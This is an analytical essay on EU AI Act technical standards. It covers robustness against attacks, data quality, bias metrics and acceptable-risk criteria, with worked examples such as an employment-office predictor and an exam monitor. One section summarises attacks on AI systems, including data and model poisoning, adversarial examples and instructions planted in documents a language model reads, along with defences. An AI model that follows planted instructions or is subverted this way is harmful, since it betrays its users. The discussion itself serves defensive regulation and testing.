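The AI Act deals with attacks in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 15(5), such systems must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against several kinds of attack:

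- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, such as the recordings from which the monitor learns.
- Model poisoning is tampering with the model or with ready-made components used in training, such as a network that the provider bought from a supplier.
- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake.
- Confidentiality attacks extract secrets, such as information about the patients whose recordings trained the monitor.

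The same paragraph also covers flaws in the model itself.

### What prEN 18282 promises

The European draft standard on these attacks, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, entered enquiry in May 2026 after a thorough rewrite that followed criticism from the Commission. The committee plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. Its introduction, scope, contents list and many of its definitions are public, but only buyers can read the clauses on measures and testing.

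According to its scope, the standard is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". If the clauses provide such criteria, an assessor could judge a defence without relying on the provider's opinion of it.

According to the contents list, the provider first determines the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. A clause on testing covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. One heading concerns what testers should assume the attacker knows. The part headed "Acceptance criteria" takes up less than a page. A text that short could still set strict criteria, but it has hardly any room for separate levels for different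 attacks and types of system.

Two principles in the introduction weaken the promise. CEN-CENELEC state that it is impossible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". They also allow a provider to use an alternative measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. The second principle matters more in practice because, unless the objective criteria also apply to alternative measures, the assessor would have to judge a written justification instead of a result.

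The draft has an Annex ZA, so its authors do intend it to support a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

### Objective criteria without a complete defence

Research supports the caution in the introduction. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at leading conferences, by designing attacks for each one. Many of the teams that developed these defences had tested them against attackers who knew how they worked, but had not tried hard enough to break them.

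Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported the best result to that date on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Its classifier labelled about 74% of them correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. Without attacks, the best classifiers get nearly all of them right.

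Testing cannot show that every possible attack on a system with complex inputs will fail, but a standard could still set an objective criterion. It could require that independent testers who know the defence, and have a stated amount of time and computing power, succeed in no more than a stated share of attempts. Two laboratories could apply that rule and compare results. The results would depend on the testers' skill and become outdated when someone invented a better attack, so the standard would also have to specify when to repeat the test. The contents list of prEN 18282 has a heading on triggers for testing during the life cycle, where a rule on retesting would naturally fit.

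For some attacks, a criterion can hold whatever method the attacker uses. To protect against poisoned data, a provider can divide its recordings into 101 separate groups, train one network on each and decide by majority vote. A tampered recording can then change only one vote. If 80 networks vote for an alarm and 21 against, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 30 recordings to reverse the result. This method reduces accuracy, because each network learns from only about 1% of the data. The guarantee fails if all 101 networks start from the same tampered ready-made component.

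Differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to training, gives a similar guarantee for confidentiality. Its strength depends on a number called ε. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient's record was in the training data, access to the trained network can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the maximum is above 99.9%. A criterion that required differential privacy without setting ε would therefore be objective, but a system could meet it with hardly any protection. The method also doesn't stop someone from copying the network.

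Inputs made to deceive large language models are among the hardest cases because these models receive both instructions and ordinary data as text. prEN 18282 defines attacks that place instructions in a user's input or in a document the system later reads. Its section on threats to generative models is less than two pages long.

Goals that allow for some attacks succeeding are easier to verify. The standard could require the heart monitor to switch to a simple hand-written alarm, based on heart rate alone, within two seconds of detecting signs of tampering. A tester can trigger the detector and time the switch. This would confirm that the fallback works after detection, but an undetected attack would still leave the monitor silent.

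## Data quality and bias: what can be counted and what must be judged

Tests of accuracy and robustness examine a system after training, while Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train and test it. Suppose a public employment office wants to offer training places to jobseekers who would otherwise still be out of work in a year. To predict who they are, it buys a program that a company trained on the records of 10,000 past jobseekers. The program would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential services.

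### What Article 10 asks for

Article 10 covers three kinds of data. Developers use training data to set the program's parameters, validation data to choose between versions, and testing data to measure how the finished program performs. Under Article 10(3), all three must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A provider may combine several datasets to meet these criteria.

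Article 10 requires data to be relevant without qualification, but only sufficiently representative, and free of errors and complete only as far as possible. A dataset with 2% of its values missing can therefore comply if nobody could have filled the gaps. The article gives no figure for any of these requirements. Under Article 10(4), the data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, so far as the intended purpose requires it. Accurate records from Lisbon may therefore be unsuitable for an office in rural Finland.

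Article 10(2) lists eight points on the provider's practices, which Davenport (2025) quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. They include the origin of the data, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measure. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Davenport convenes the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on datasets and on bias.

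The 2026 amendments did not change these criteria but moved the rule on sensitive data. To check whether its program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider has to know which people in its test data belong to that minority. EU law generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The European Parliament and Council deleted Article 10(5), which contained an exception for checking and correcting bias, and put the exception in a new Article 4a. The new article also extends it to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk.

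A provider that uses sensitive personal data to correct bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must not let other parties access the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The deletion rule could make repeated testing difficult, because a provider that deletes its data on ethnic origin after correcting one version of a system may have to collect them again for the next. The ban on access by other parties also appears to prevent the provider from giving the data to an independent laboratory.

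JTC 21 was not writing a standard for this exception in June 2025. Davenport's reasons were that the exception is a conditional permission, which providers need not use, and that the committee lacked specific expertise and earlier work to draw on. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise phrases like "strictly necessary".

### What a computer can count

SC 42's main work on data quality is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. In its overview of standards related to bias, *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) refers readers to the draft of Part 2 for data quality measures. Part 3 contains requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2025). Part 4 sets out common approaches for organisations of any type or size (CEN, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2025). Parts 3 and 4 therefore consist mainly of process requirements and guidance.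 Both went to enquiry in Europe from January to April 2025. JTC 21's technical report, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, adapts its quality characteristics and measures from Part 2 and older ISO standards.

Measures of data quality are often simple ratios. The three below are common forms, but a provider claiming conformity with Part 2 has to use that standard's definitions.

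completeness = 1 − (missing values / required values)

duplicate rate = (records − distinct records) / records

label disagreement = records that two people label differently / records that both label

If each of the 10,000 jobseekers has 20 required fields, the dataset should contain 200,000 values. If 4,000 are missing, completeness is 98%. But if 3,000 of those missing values are in the records of 1,000 recent immigrants, completeness is 85% for them and 99.4% for everyone else. A standard could easily require a completeness figure for each group, but someone would first have to choose the groups.

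The duplicate rate also depends on a decision about what a record should represent. Suppose the 10,000 records come from 9,600 people, because some lost their jobs twice. Then 4% of the records are duplicates if each should represent a person, but none are if each should represent a period of unemployment.

To measure label disagreement, the company could ask two caseworkers to read the same 500 files and mark the jobseekers whose main obstacle is poor health. If they differ on 60 files, the disagreement rate is 12%. The company then knows that its labels are unreliable, but not which caseworker is right or whether both misunderstand the same illness.

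Errors are harder to count than gaps. A computer can flag an applicant aged 230, but it can't detect that a clerk typed 23 for someone aged 32. To find such errors, the company would have to compare a random sample of records with birth certificates or other documents. If it checked 300 records and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failures in a robustness test.

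### Representative of whom?

Representativeness is the hardest of the criteria to turn into a number, because the same dataset can represent one population well and another badly. The company has to decide whether the population is everyone out of work or only those who register, and whether it is last year's jobseekers or next year's. After that, it can compare the share of each group in its data, pᵢ, with the group's share in the population, qᵢ:

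D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

D is the fraction of records the company would have to replace to make the shares match. It is 0 if the shares already match and 1 if the data and the population have no group in common.

Suppose half of the office's jobseekers are women, half are over 50, and age and sex are unrelated. The company's dataset consists of 5,000 women under 50 and 5,000 men over 50.

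| Group | Share of jobseekers | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 50% |
| Over 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Women under 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Women over 50 | 25% | 0% |
| Men under 50 | 25% | 0% |
| Men over 50 | 25% | 50% |

D is 0 for sex and 0 for age, so the dataset looks perfectly representative on each. For the four combinations of sex and age, D is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, because the dataset leaves out groups that make up half of all jobseekers.

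The program's predictions for those people are then little more than guesses. Suppose 20% of the younger women in the data and 50% of the older men were still unemployed after a year. The program can reproduce both figures by learning either that being over 50 adds 30 percentage points to the risk or that being male does. It would predict a 50% risk for an older woman if it had learned the first pattern and 20% if it had learned the second, and her real risk might be 60%. Testing the program on more records of younger women and older men would not reveal which pattern it had learned.

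A standard cannot simply require a small D for every combination. Ten characteristics with two values each form 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records would include fewer than ten people per combination on average. Somebody has to choose which combinations matter, and that choice depends on knowledge of the labour market and discrimination law.

Exact proportions can also be the wrong aim. If one jobseeker in 200 comes from the fishing industry, a proportional dataset of 10,000 people contains only 50 of them, too few to learn much from or to test on reliably. If the company raised their number to 1,000 while keeping the total at 10,000, D for that characteristic would rise from 0 to 0.095, although the data would serve these jobseekers better. "Sufficiently representative" makes more sense if it means having enough data on each group for the purpose, which a single distance from the population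 can't measure.

The table sorts the main properties by how much of the work is counting.

| Property | What can be counted | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing values | Which fields, and which people, the data need |
| Duplicates | Repeated records | What one record represents |
| Agreement of labels | Records labelled differently | What the label is supposed to mean |
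| Correctness | Impossible values, mismatches with documents | Which source to treat as true |
| Representativeness | Distance between two sets of shares | Which population, groups and combinations |
| Relevance | How strongly a field predicts the outcome | Whether the program ought to use that field |

Relevance depends most on judgement. An applicant's postcode may predict unemployment very well because employers avoid people from certain districts. That makes it statistically relevant, but an office might decide that it should not affect a decision about training.

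### The draft on datasets: prEN 18284

JTC 21 intends prEN 18284 to cover data properties such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, the document "defines metrics and methodology" for assessing these properties in training, validation and testing data for any AI technology. The scope covers both requirements and guidance but mentions no minimum values. The metrics would be measurement requirements if the standard makes their use compulsory.

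An outline from June 2025, which Davenport presented, shows how the committee divided the subject. One clause covers dataset governance, in line with Article 10(2), and others cover raw data, annotations (the labels that people add), release, maintenance and retirement. Another concerns the use of datasets, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. On an ordinary reading, this would rule out information leaking between training and testing data even when no record appears in both, for example when a jobseeker has registered twice under different numbers.

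The outline of prEN 18284 refers to the bias standard for methods of removing bias from data and labels, and to the cybersecurity standard for poisoned data. Such references don't count as covering a legal requirement. So if the final text adds no requirements of its own, a provider that applies only prEN 18284 will have no presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 10 on bias.

Progress has been slow. In December 2025 ETUC described the dataset draft as work in progress that needed more contributions. The working group reviewed it and the bias draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. In February ETUC reported that the group aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before the enquiry. The DIN entry lists no draft for sale.

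### Why good data can still produce bad behaviour

A dataset can be complete and correct and still teach a program something harmful, because it may be an accurate record of unfair treatment. Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements shows how this can happen without any instruction to discriminate. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Women were 93% of those who saw the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the one for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found in 2025 that the system discriminated. Meta rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms look for the people most interested in an advertisement. Even if Meta is right about people's interests, correcting errors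 in the data would not change the result.

Labels can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. The employment office's records show who was registered as unemployed for a year. Someone who gives up looking after eight months and leaves the register counts as a success, just like someone who found work. The program then learns that people likely to give up don't need a training place. Counting label errors would not reveal this problem, but Article 10(2) requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure, which might.

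The type of model matters too. Suppose that for 9,000 of the 10,000 jobseekers, an employment gap raises the risk of long-term unemployment from 20% to 50%. For the other 1,000, who are seasonal workers, gaps are normal and the risk is 20% with or without one. Half the people in each group have a gap. The company chooses a model that adds a fixed number of points for each characteristic, and fits it by minimising the squared error over all 10,000 people.

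| | Real risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobseekers, no gap | 20% | 21.5% |
| Other jobseekers, gap | 50% | 48.5% |
| Seasonal workers, no gap | 20% | 6.5% |
| Seasonal workers, gap | 20% | 33.5% |

The predictions are off by 1.5 points for most people and by 13.5 points for every seasonal worker. The data contain no mistakes and represent both groups in the right proportions. The errors arise because the model has to give every gap the same weight, and the larger group mostly determines that weight. A model that could treat gaps differently for seasonal workers would have learned the correct risks from the same records. Data quality standards therefore can't replace tests of the trained system.

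### When someone else trained the model

The company might replace its program with one that uses another firm's large language model to read caseworkers' notes and estimate the risk. The company has never seen the vast amount of text the model learned from, so it can't check that text for missing values, let alone for representativeness.

Article 10 does not clearly cover a company that only writes instructions for a ready-made model. Under Article 10(1), systems that use techniques involving training must be developed on data that meet the criteria "whenever such data sets are used". For systems developed without such techniques, Article 10(6) applies the criteria only to testing data. The company could argue that it trained nothing, so only its testing data must meet the criteria. An authority could answer that the system depends on training, whoever did it, and that Article 10 would fail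 in its purpose if a provider could avoid it by buying the model.

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments address part of the problem through contracts. Article 25(4) now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose AI models. The article does not require suppliers to hand over their training data, and they could well offer a summary and access for testing instead.

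If a company turns an existing general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small company that ignores such a notice becomes responsible for a model it may know almost nothing about.

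If the company trains the model further on its own 10,000 records, those records are training data and must meet the criteria. This further training might not remove what the model learned before, so carefully chosen testing data is the best evidence available. The testing data must include groups that the company's records cover poorly, such as women over 50.

### Bias, and who does not want it

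SC 42's technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes ways to assess and treat bias and, according to Smith, defines 23 types of it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, which JTC 21 adopted as a European technical specification in 2024, focuses on treatment. DIN's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* describes its contents as mitigation techniques for use throughout the system's life cycle. The contents list published by ISO/IEC (2024) starts with identifying stakeholders and their needs, then covers procurement, data sources and acceptance criteria. Some of the techniques change the data, and others change the algorithm or its training.

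Reweighting is a common technique of the first kind. Suppose the employment office now has a better dataset, with 5,000 jobseekers over 50 and 5,000 under 50, and women and men in both groups. Half of the older jobseekers and a fifth of the younger ones were still out of work after a year. The company can count each older long-term unemployed person as 0.7 of a person and each younger one as 1.75, and adjust the weights of the others so that each age group still counts as 5,000 people. Both groups then have a long-term unemployment rate of 35%, and the program no longer learns that age raises the risk.

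Whether this is an improvement depends on what caused the difference. If younger people leave the register without finding work, reweighting might correct a fault in the records. If employers are reluctant to hire people over 50, the difference is real, and a program that ignores it will deny training places to people who need them. The calculation is the same in both cases. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that TS 12791 and the European report on data governance avoid directly addressing the contested question of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

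That leaves the question to prEN 18283, the draft European standard on bias. Its scope, as given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers bias in data and bias from algorithmic factors. Those factors include design choices, such as using the simple model that worked badly for the seasonal workers. In the context of the AI Act, the standard addresses bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

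The reference to the specification keeps tests from reporting intended preferences as faults, such as when an office running a programme for people under 25 wants its system to favour them. But it also makes the provider's own description of the system the starting point for deciding what counts as bias. A company could specify that its program should find "candidates who resemble our most successful staff" and then treat the resulting preference for men as intended. Article 10 of the Act limits this by requiring providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not those biases are intended.

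### Why one system cannot meet every fairness measure

Suppose the company tests its program on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger jobseekers. Of these, 500 older and 200 younger people would be unemployed for more than a year. In both groups, the program offers a place to 80% of the people who need one (the true positive rate) and to 20% of those who don't (the false positive rate).

| Measure | What must be equal | Over 50 | Under 50 |
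|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all people offered a place | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Equal opportunity | Share of people in need who get an offer | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Predictive equality | Share of people not in need who get an offer | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Predictive parity | Share of offers that go to people in need | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

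The program makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which seems fair. Yet an offer is right 80% of the time for an older person and only 50% of the time for a younger one. The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that really is in need. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and v the share of offers that are right, then

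v / (1 − v) = (t / f) × b / (1 − b)

For both groups, t / f is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For the older jobseekers, b / (1 − b) is 1, so v / (1 − v) is 4 and v is 80%. For the younger ones, b / (1 − b) is 0.25, so v / (1 − v) is 1 and v is 50%. If t and f are the same in both groups but b differs, v must differ too, as long as the program finds some of the people in need and makes some false offers. To raise v to 80% for younger people while still finding 80% of those in need, the program would have to lower their false positive rate to 5%, and the two groups' error rates would no longer match.

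Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for programs that give each person a risk score. Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

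Some replies accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that many models can satisfy several measures at once if small differences are allowed. The formula shows that this is possible when a program is very accurate. If the program found 90% of the people in need and made false offers to 2% of the others, its offers would be right 98% of the time for older jobseekers and 92% for younger ones, a gap of 6 points instead of 30. Few programs that predict what will happen to people over a whole year are that accurate.

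Other critics argue that some of the measures don't describe fairness. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden imagined people in two rooms, each carrying a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor that reads the labels treats everyone alike, but its error rates differ between the rooms if the coins in one room have higher chances than those in the other. Hedden concluded that, of the usual statistical measures, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. A score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people in each group who receive a score of 60% turn out to be in need. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel also criticised measures based on error rates, because equalising error rates can mean treating people with the same risk differently.

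This reply is persuasive when the scores reflect real chances, as the labels on the coins do by definition. The employment office has no such labels, and its base rates of 50% and 20% come from a register that people also leave for reasons other than finding work. In 2016, Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian set out the choice between two assumptions. One is that the data show people as they are. The other is that the groups are really alike and the recorded difference comes from bias. Different measures of fairness make sense under each, and the data alone can't show which assumption is true.

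Ben Green argued in 2022 that the debate focuses too narrowly on a single decision. The office could reduce the conflict by funding more training places, so that a wrong prediction did people less harm. A product standard can't require that, but the point also explains why the right measure depends on the use. Here, a false positive wastes a place and a false negative leaves someone without help. If the office used the same program to select people for fraud checks, a false positive would harm the person more than a false negative, and predictive equality would matter much more.

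### Who chooses the measure

No standard can require an imperfect program to satisfy every measure of bias at once if base rates differ between groups. A committee could still prescribe one measure for a given use, such as equal opportunity for programs that distribute help. In June 2025 the outline of the bias standard had a heading on measures of bias, and Davenport had written "help welcomed" beside it.

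The draft, which went to public comment in October 2026, leaves the choice of metric to the provider. According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that the metrics can't all be optimised at once. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose and justify a metric and set error tolerances before testing. It records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

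These are process requirements combined with a duty to measure. For the same learned behaviour, the company could choose equal opportunity for its program and report a perfect score, or choose predictive parity and report a gap of 30 points. Since it has to justify its choice, an authority could object to a measure that seemed chosen for its result, but the standard would not specify which measure was correct.

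The draft is stricter in one respect. Napolitano reports that the tests must show that a system is acceptable, whereas other approaches would presume so until someone proved otherwise. This makes a large difference when samples are small. Suppose the company sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points and tests 100 people in need from each group. The program finds 80 of the older people and 78 of the younger. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 13 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, so the company could declare the program fair. If the company had to show that the difference was below 5 points, the program would fail. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the program would pass. A provider could no longer benefit from testing too few people, although it could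 still choose a wider tolerance.

The draft makes tests compulsory for the data and for the system's output, but only recommends them for real-world outcomes. Caseworkers might follow the program's advice for younger jobseekers and often overrule it for older ones. The output would then meet the tolerance even though older jobseekers received fewer places. To detect this, someone would have to compare the places given with the program's recommendations.

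Davis and Schmidt warned in 2025 that the committee might write something too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive to suit the many uses of AI. The draft avoids being too prescriptive by fixing the steps and leaving the content to each provider. It may still be too vague, depending on how much a justification must contain, and few people will be able to judge. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A younger woman refused a training place would have no right to know in advance which measure the company had chosen or how large a difference it would tolerate.

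## Acceptable risk: criteria the provider must set for itself

Choosing a tolerance for bias is part of a wider decision about how much risk to accept, because Article 9 of the Act requires the residual risk of every high-risk system to be acceptable. According to its scope statement, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

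The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the draft uses the same definition. The drafters had trouble with the term at first. In December 2024 ETUC reported that the Commission was amending its request, partly to clarify the term.

A company does not have to multiply probability by severity to combine them. Multiplying would require severity to be a number, and would treat a 1 in 100 chance of a small harm the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm a hundred times worse. According to a note in the draft, its definition of severity "does not imply numerical measure", so many companies sort harms into a few classes, such as minor, serious and fatal, and set a limit on the probability of each.

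### From hazard to residual risk

Suppose a company sells universities a program that watches students through their webcams during online exams and reports suspected cheating, a high-risk use under Annex III. The developers trained it on recordings that invigilators had labelled, so nobody wrote down what counts as suspicious. The company worries most that the program will report an honest student and the university will then withhold that student's result.

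Only buyers can read the draft's detailed clauses, but the contents list shows that the criteria for acceptable risk come before the analysis of the system. This order matters because a company that already knows its system's error rate can choose a limit just above it. The contents list also places a policy for setting the criteria under management's responsibilities.

The company then looks for hazards, which CEN-CENELEC define as potential sources of harm. One hazard might be that the program has learned to treat frequent sideways glances as cheating. A hazardous situation, which exposes people to the hazard, arises when a student with involuntary eye movements sits an exam. An engineer can list the ways a machine's parts might break, but this company may not know that its program reacts to glances until somebody tests for it.

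To estimate the risk, the company can multiply the probabilities along the chain of events. Suppose 2 in 1,000 students have such eye movements, the camera is close enough to record them in half of the exams, and the program then reports 30% of those students:

0.002 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0003

That makes 3 wrongly withheld results per 10,000 exams. But for a student with the condition, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, in every exam. This hazard would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the average risk, so the company also needs a limit for the people who bear most of the risk. Article 9 requires providers to consider effects on people under 18 and on other vulnerable groups. The draft's definition of a vulnerable group includes people who are more exposed to risk because of a protected characteristic, such as a disability.

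In the evaluation step, the company compares each estimate with its criteria. Testing supplies the evidence, and Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. The draft also covers testing in real-world conditions, where participants may have to give informed consent. Requiring consent can distort the results. If students with involuntary eye movements are reluctant to volunteer for a webcam test, the company will find fewer wrong reports than universities see later.

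If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it, following an order of preference that engineers call the hierarchy of controls. Article 9 first requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". The company could retrain the program on more varied recordings or remove the eye tracking. The next step is to control the remaining risk, for example by having a person review each report before the university acts on it. Information and training for deployers come last, since a warning in the instructions works only if somebody follows it.

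The company must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The overall judgement guards against splitting one hazard into several so that each falls under the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 for each hazard, and misread movements cause a wrong report in 1 exam out of 500. The company could split "misread movements" into five hazards (eyes, hands, posture, lighting and background), each with a risk of 1 in 2,500, and all five would pass.

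After launch, the provider collects and reviews experience from use to find out whether it must correct anything. Complaints alone would make the error rate look too low. If students sit 200,000 university exams a year and the program wrongly reports 1 honest student in 1,000, about 200 students lose their results. If only 30 of them appeal successfully, counting those appeals would give an error rate of about 1 in 6,700.

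### One system, two limits

Suppose Company A and Company B sell the same exam monitor. Each tests it on 10,000 exams taken by volunteers who agreed not to cheat, and each finds 10 false reports of cheating. The companies differ only in the limit on false reports they set before testing.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable rate of harmful errors | 1 in 500 exams | 1 in 5,000 exams |
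| Measured rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 1 in 590 | 1 in 590 |
| Result under the company's own criterion | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Both companies can follow every step of the process and keep equally good records. Company A may then sell its product, while Company B must first reduce the risk, even though students face the same risk from both. This is a clear example of a process requirement, since the same learned behaviour passes or fails depending on a number the provider chose.

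The arrangement also penalises caution. Company B could solve its problem by raising its limit to 1 in 500, and the draft's contents list includes a process for updating the criteria. An assessor would have good reason to question a change made soon after a disappointing test.

Company B could instead have a person at the university review every report. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, the rate falls to 1 in 5,000, which just meets the limit. But under the draft, the provider sets its criteria for the intended purpose and also for reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a tenth of universities skip the review to save money, the average rate is

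0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00028

or about 1 in 3,600, and Company B still fails.

The choice of unit matters almost as much as the number. If errors are independent, a student who sits eight exams a year has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁸, about 0.8% or 1 in 125, of getting at least one wrong report. Company A meets a limit of 1 in 500 per exam, but its rate per student per year would be about four times that limit.

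### What limits the provider's choice

CEN-CENELEC define acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Company A writes down the number, but that number is supposed to reflect what society accepts, regardless of what would suit the company's sales. The draft has an annex of about a page on objective evidence for such criteria, so just stating that 1 in 500 seems reasonable should not be enough.

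Useful data for the exam monitor might include the error rate of human invigilators. If they wrongly accuse 1 honest student in 4,000, Company A's limit is eight times their rate, and the company would struggle to show that students accept it. The company could also ask students whether they do. One note in the draft describes consultation as useful for considering different views when defining the criteria, and another allows proxies, such as advocacy groups, to represent the people affected. These are only notes, so a duty to consult would have to come from the clauses themselves.

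According to the introduction, the provider also takes the state of the art into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. If established exam monitors made one harmful error in 10,000 exams, a limit of 1 in 500 would be hard to defend. This comparison is less useful for a new kind of product, for which there is no accepted practice, or in a market where every product is poor.

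The law limits the choice more firmly. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, even below the limit they set for themselves. If an affordable change to the training data would bring Company A's error rate down to 1 in 5,000, the company cannot decline to make it just because 1 in 1,000 already meets its criterion. Under Article 82, a national authority can also demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A student with a disability can bring a discrimination claim whatever the company wrote in its risk file.

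Most of these checks happen after the sale. The provider of an exam monitor assesses its own conformity, so no outside body has to approve the limit beforehand. If the Commission cites the standard, an authority that objects to a limit of 1 in 500 will also have to overcome the presumption of conformity, to the extent that Annex ZA (one page long in the draft) lists Article 9 as covered.

### Probabilities for rare and new cases

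All of this assumes that the provider can estimate the probability of harm, but an overall error rate gives little information about rare cases, such as the pacemaker patients in the heart monitor test.

The testers can still estimate how often the program will meet something unfamiliar, if they note every peculiarity in the 10,000 test exams, such as an eye condition, a headrest or a flickering lamp. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next exam has a peculiarity not seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of exams observed. If 40 kinds of peculiarity turned up exactly once, that is

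40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

or about 800 of the 200,000 exams in a year. If the program handled all 40 one-off cases correctly, its error rate on unfamiliar cases is probably below about 7%. Even so, unfamiliar cases alone could cause harmful errors in up to 0.03% of all exams, which is more than the 0.02% that Company B accepts for everything.

The rule works only if future exams resemble those in the test. If a manufacturer releases glasses with a small display that makes the wearer's eyes flicker, the company can't get a probability for the new situation from the old recordings. It also can't infer one from the program's design, as an engineer could for a relief valve.

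Medical device standards have rules for cases where a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for these devices, requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate and control the risk. IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, has a stricter rule for sorting software into safety classes. The manufacturer must assume that the software will fail and consider whether anything outside it would prevent the harm.

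Under that assumption, the company behind the exam monitor would shift its attention from the rate of wrong reports to what happens after one. If a university can't withhold a result until a person has watched the recording and heard the student, each wrong report does less damage, however often they occur. This approach seems better for inputs nobody can sample, but it would be wasteful for common ones that a company can test cheaply. The definitions in prEN 18228 contain no such rule. Its clause on risk estimation would be the natural place for one.

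### Interference with fundamental rights

Severity scales in product safety typically run from minor injury to death. The Act requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights in the same process as safety risks, but risks to rights are much harder to place on such a scale. CEN-CENELEC took their definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees writing safety standards, and added "interference with fundamental rights". They removed damage to property and the environment, which now counts as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

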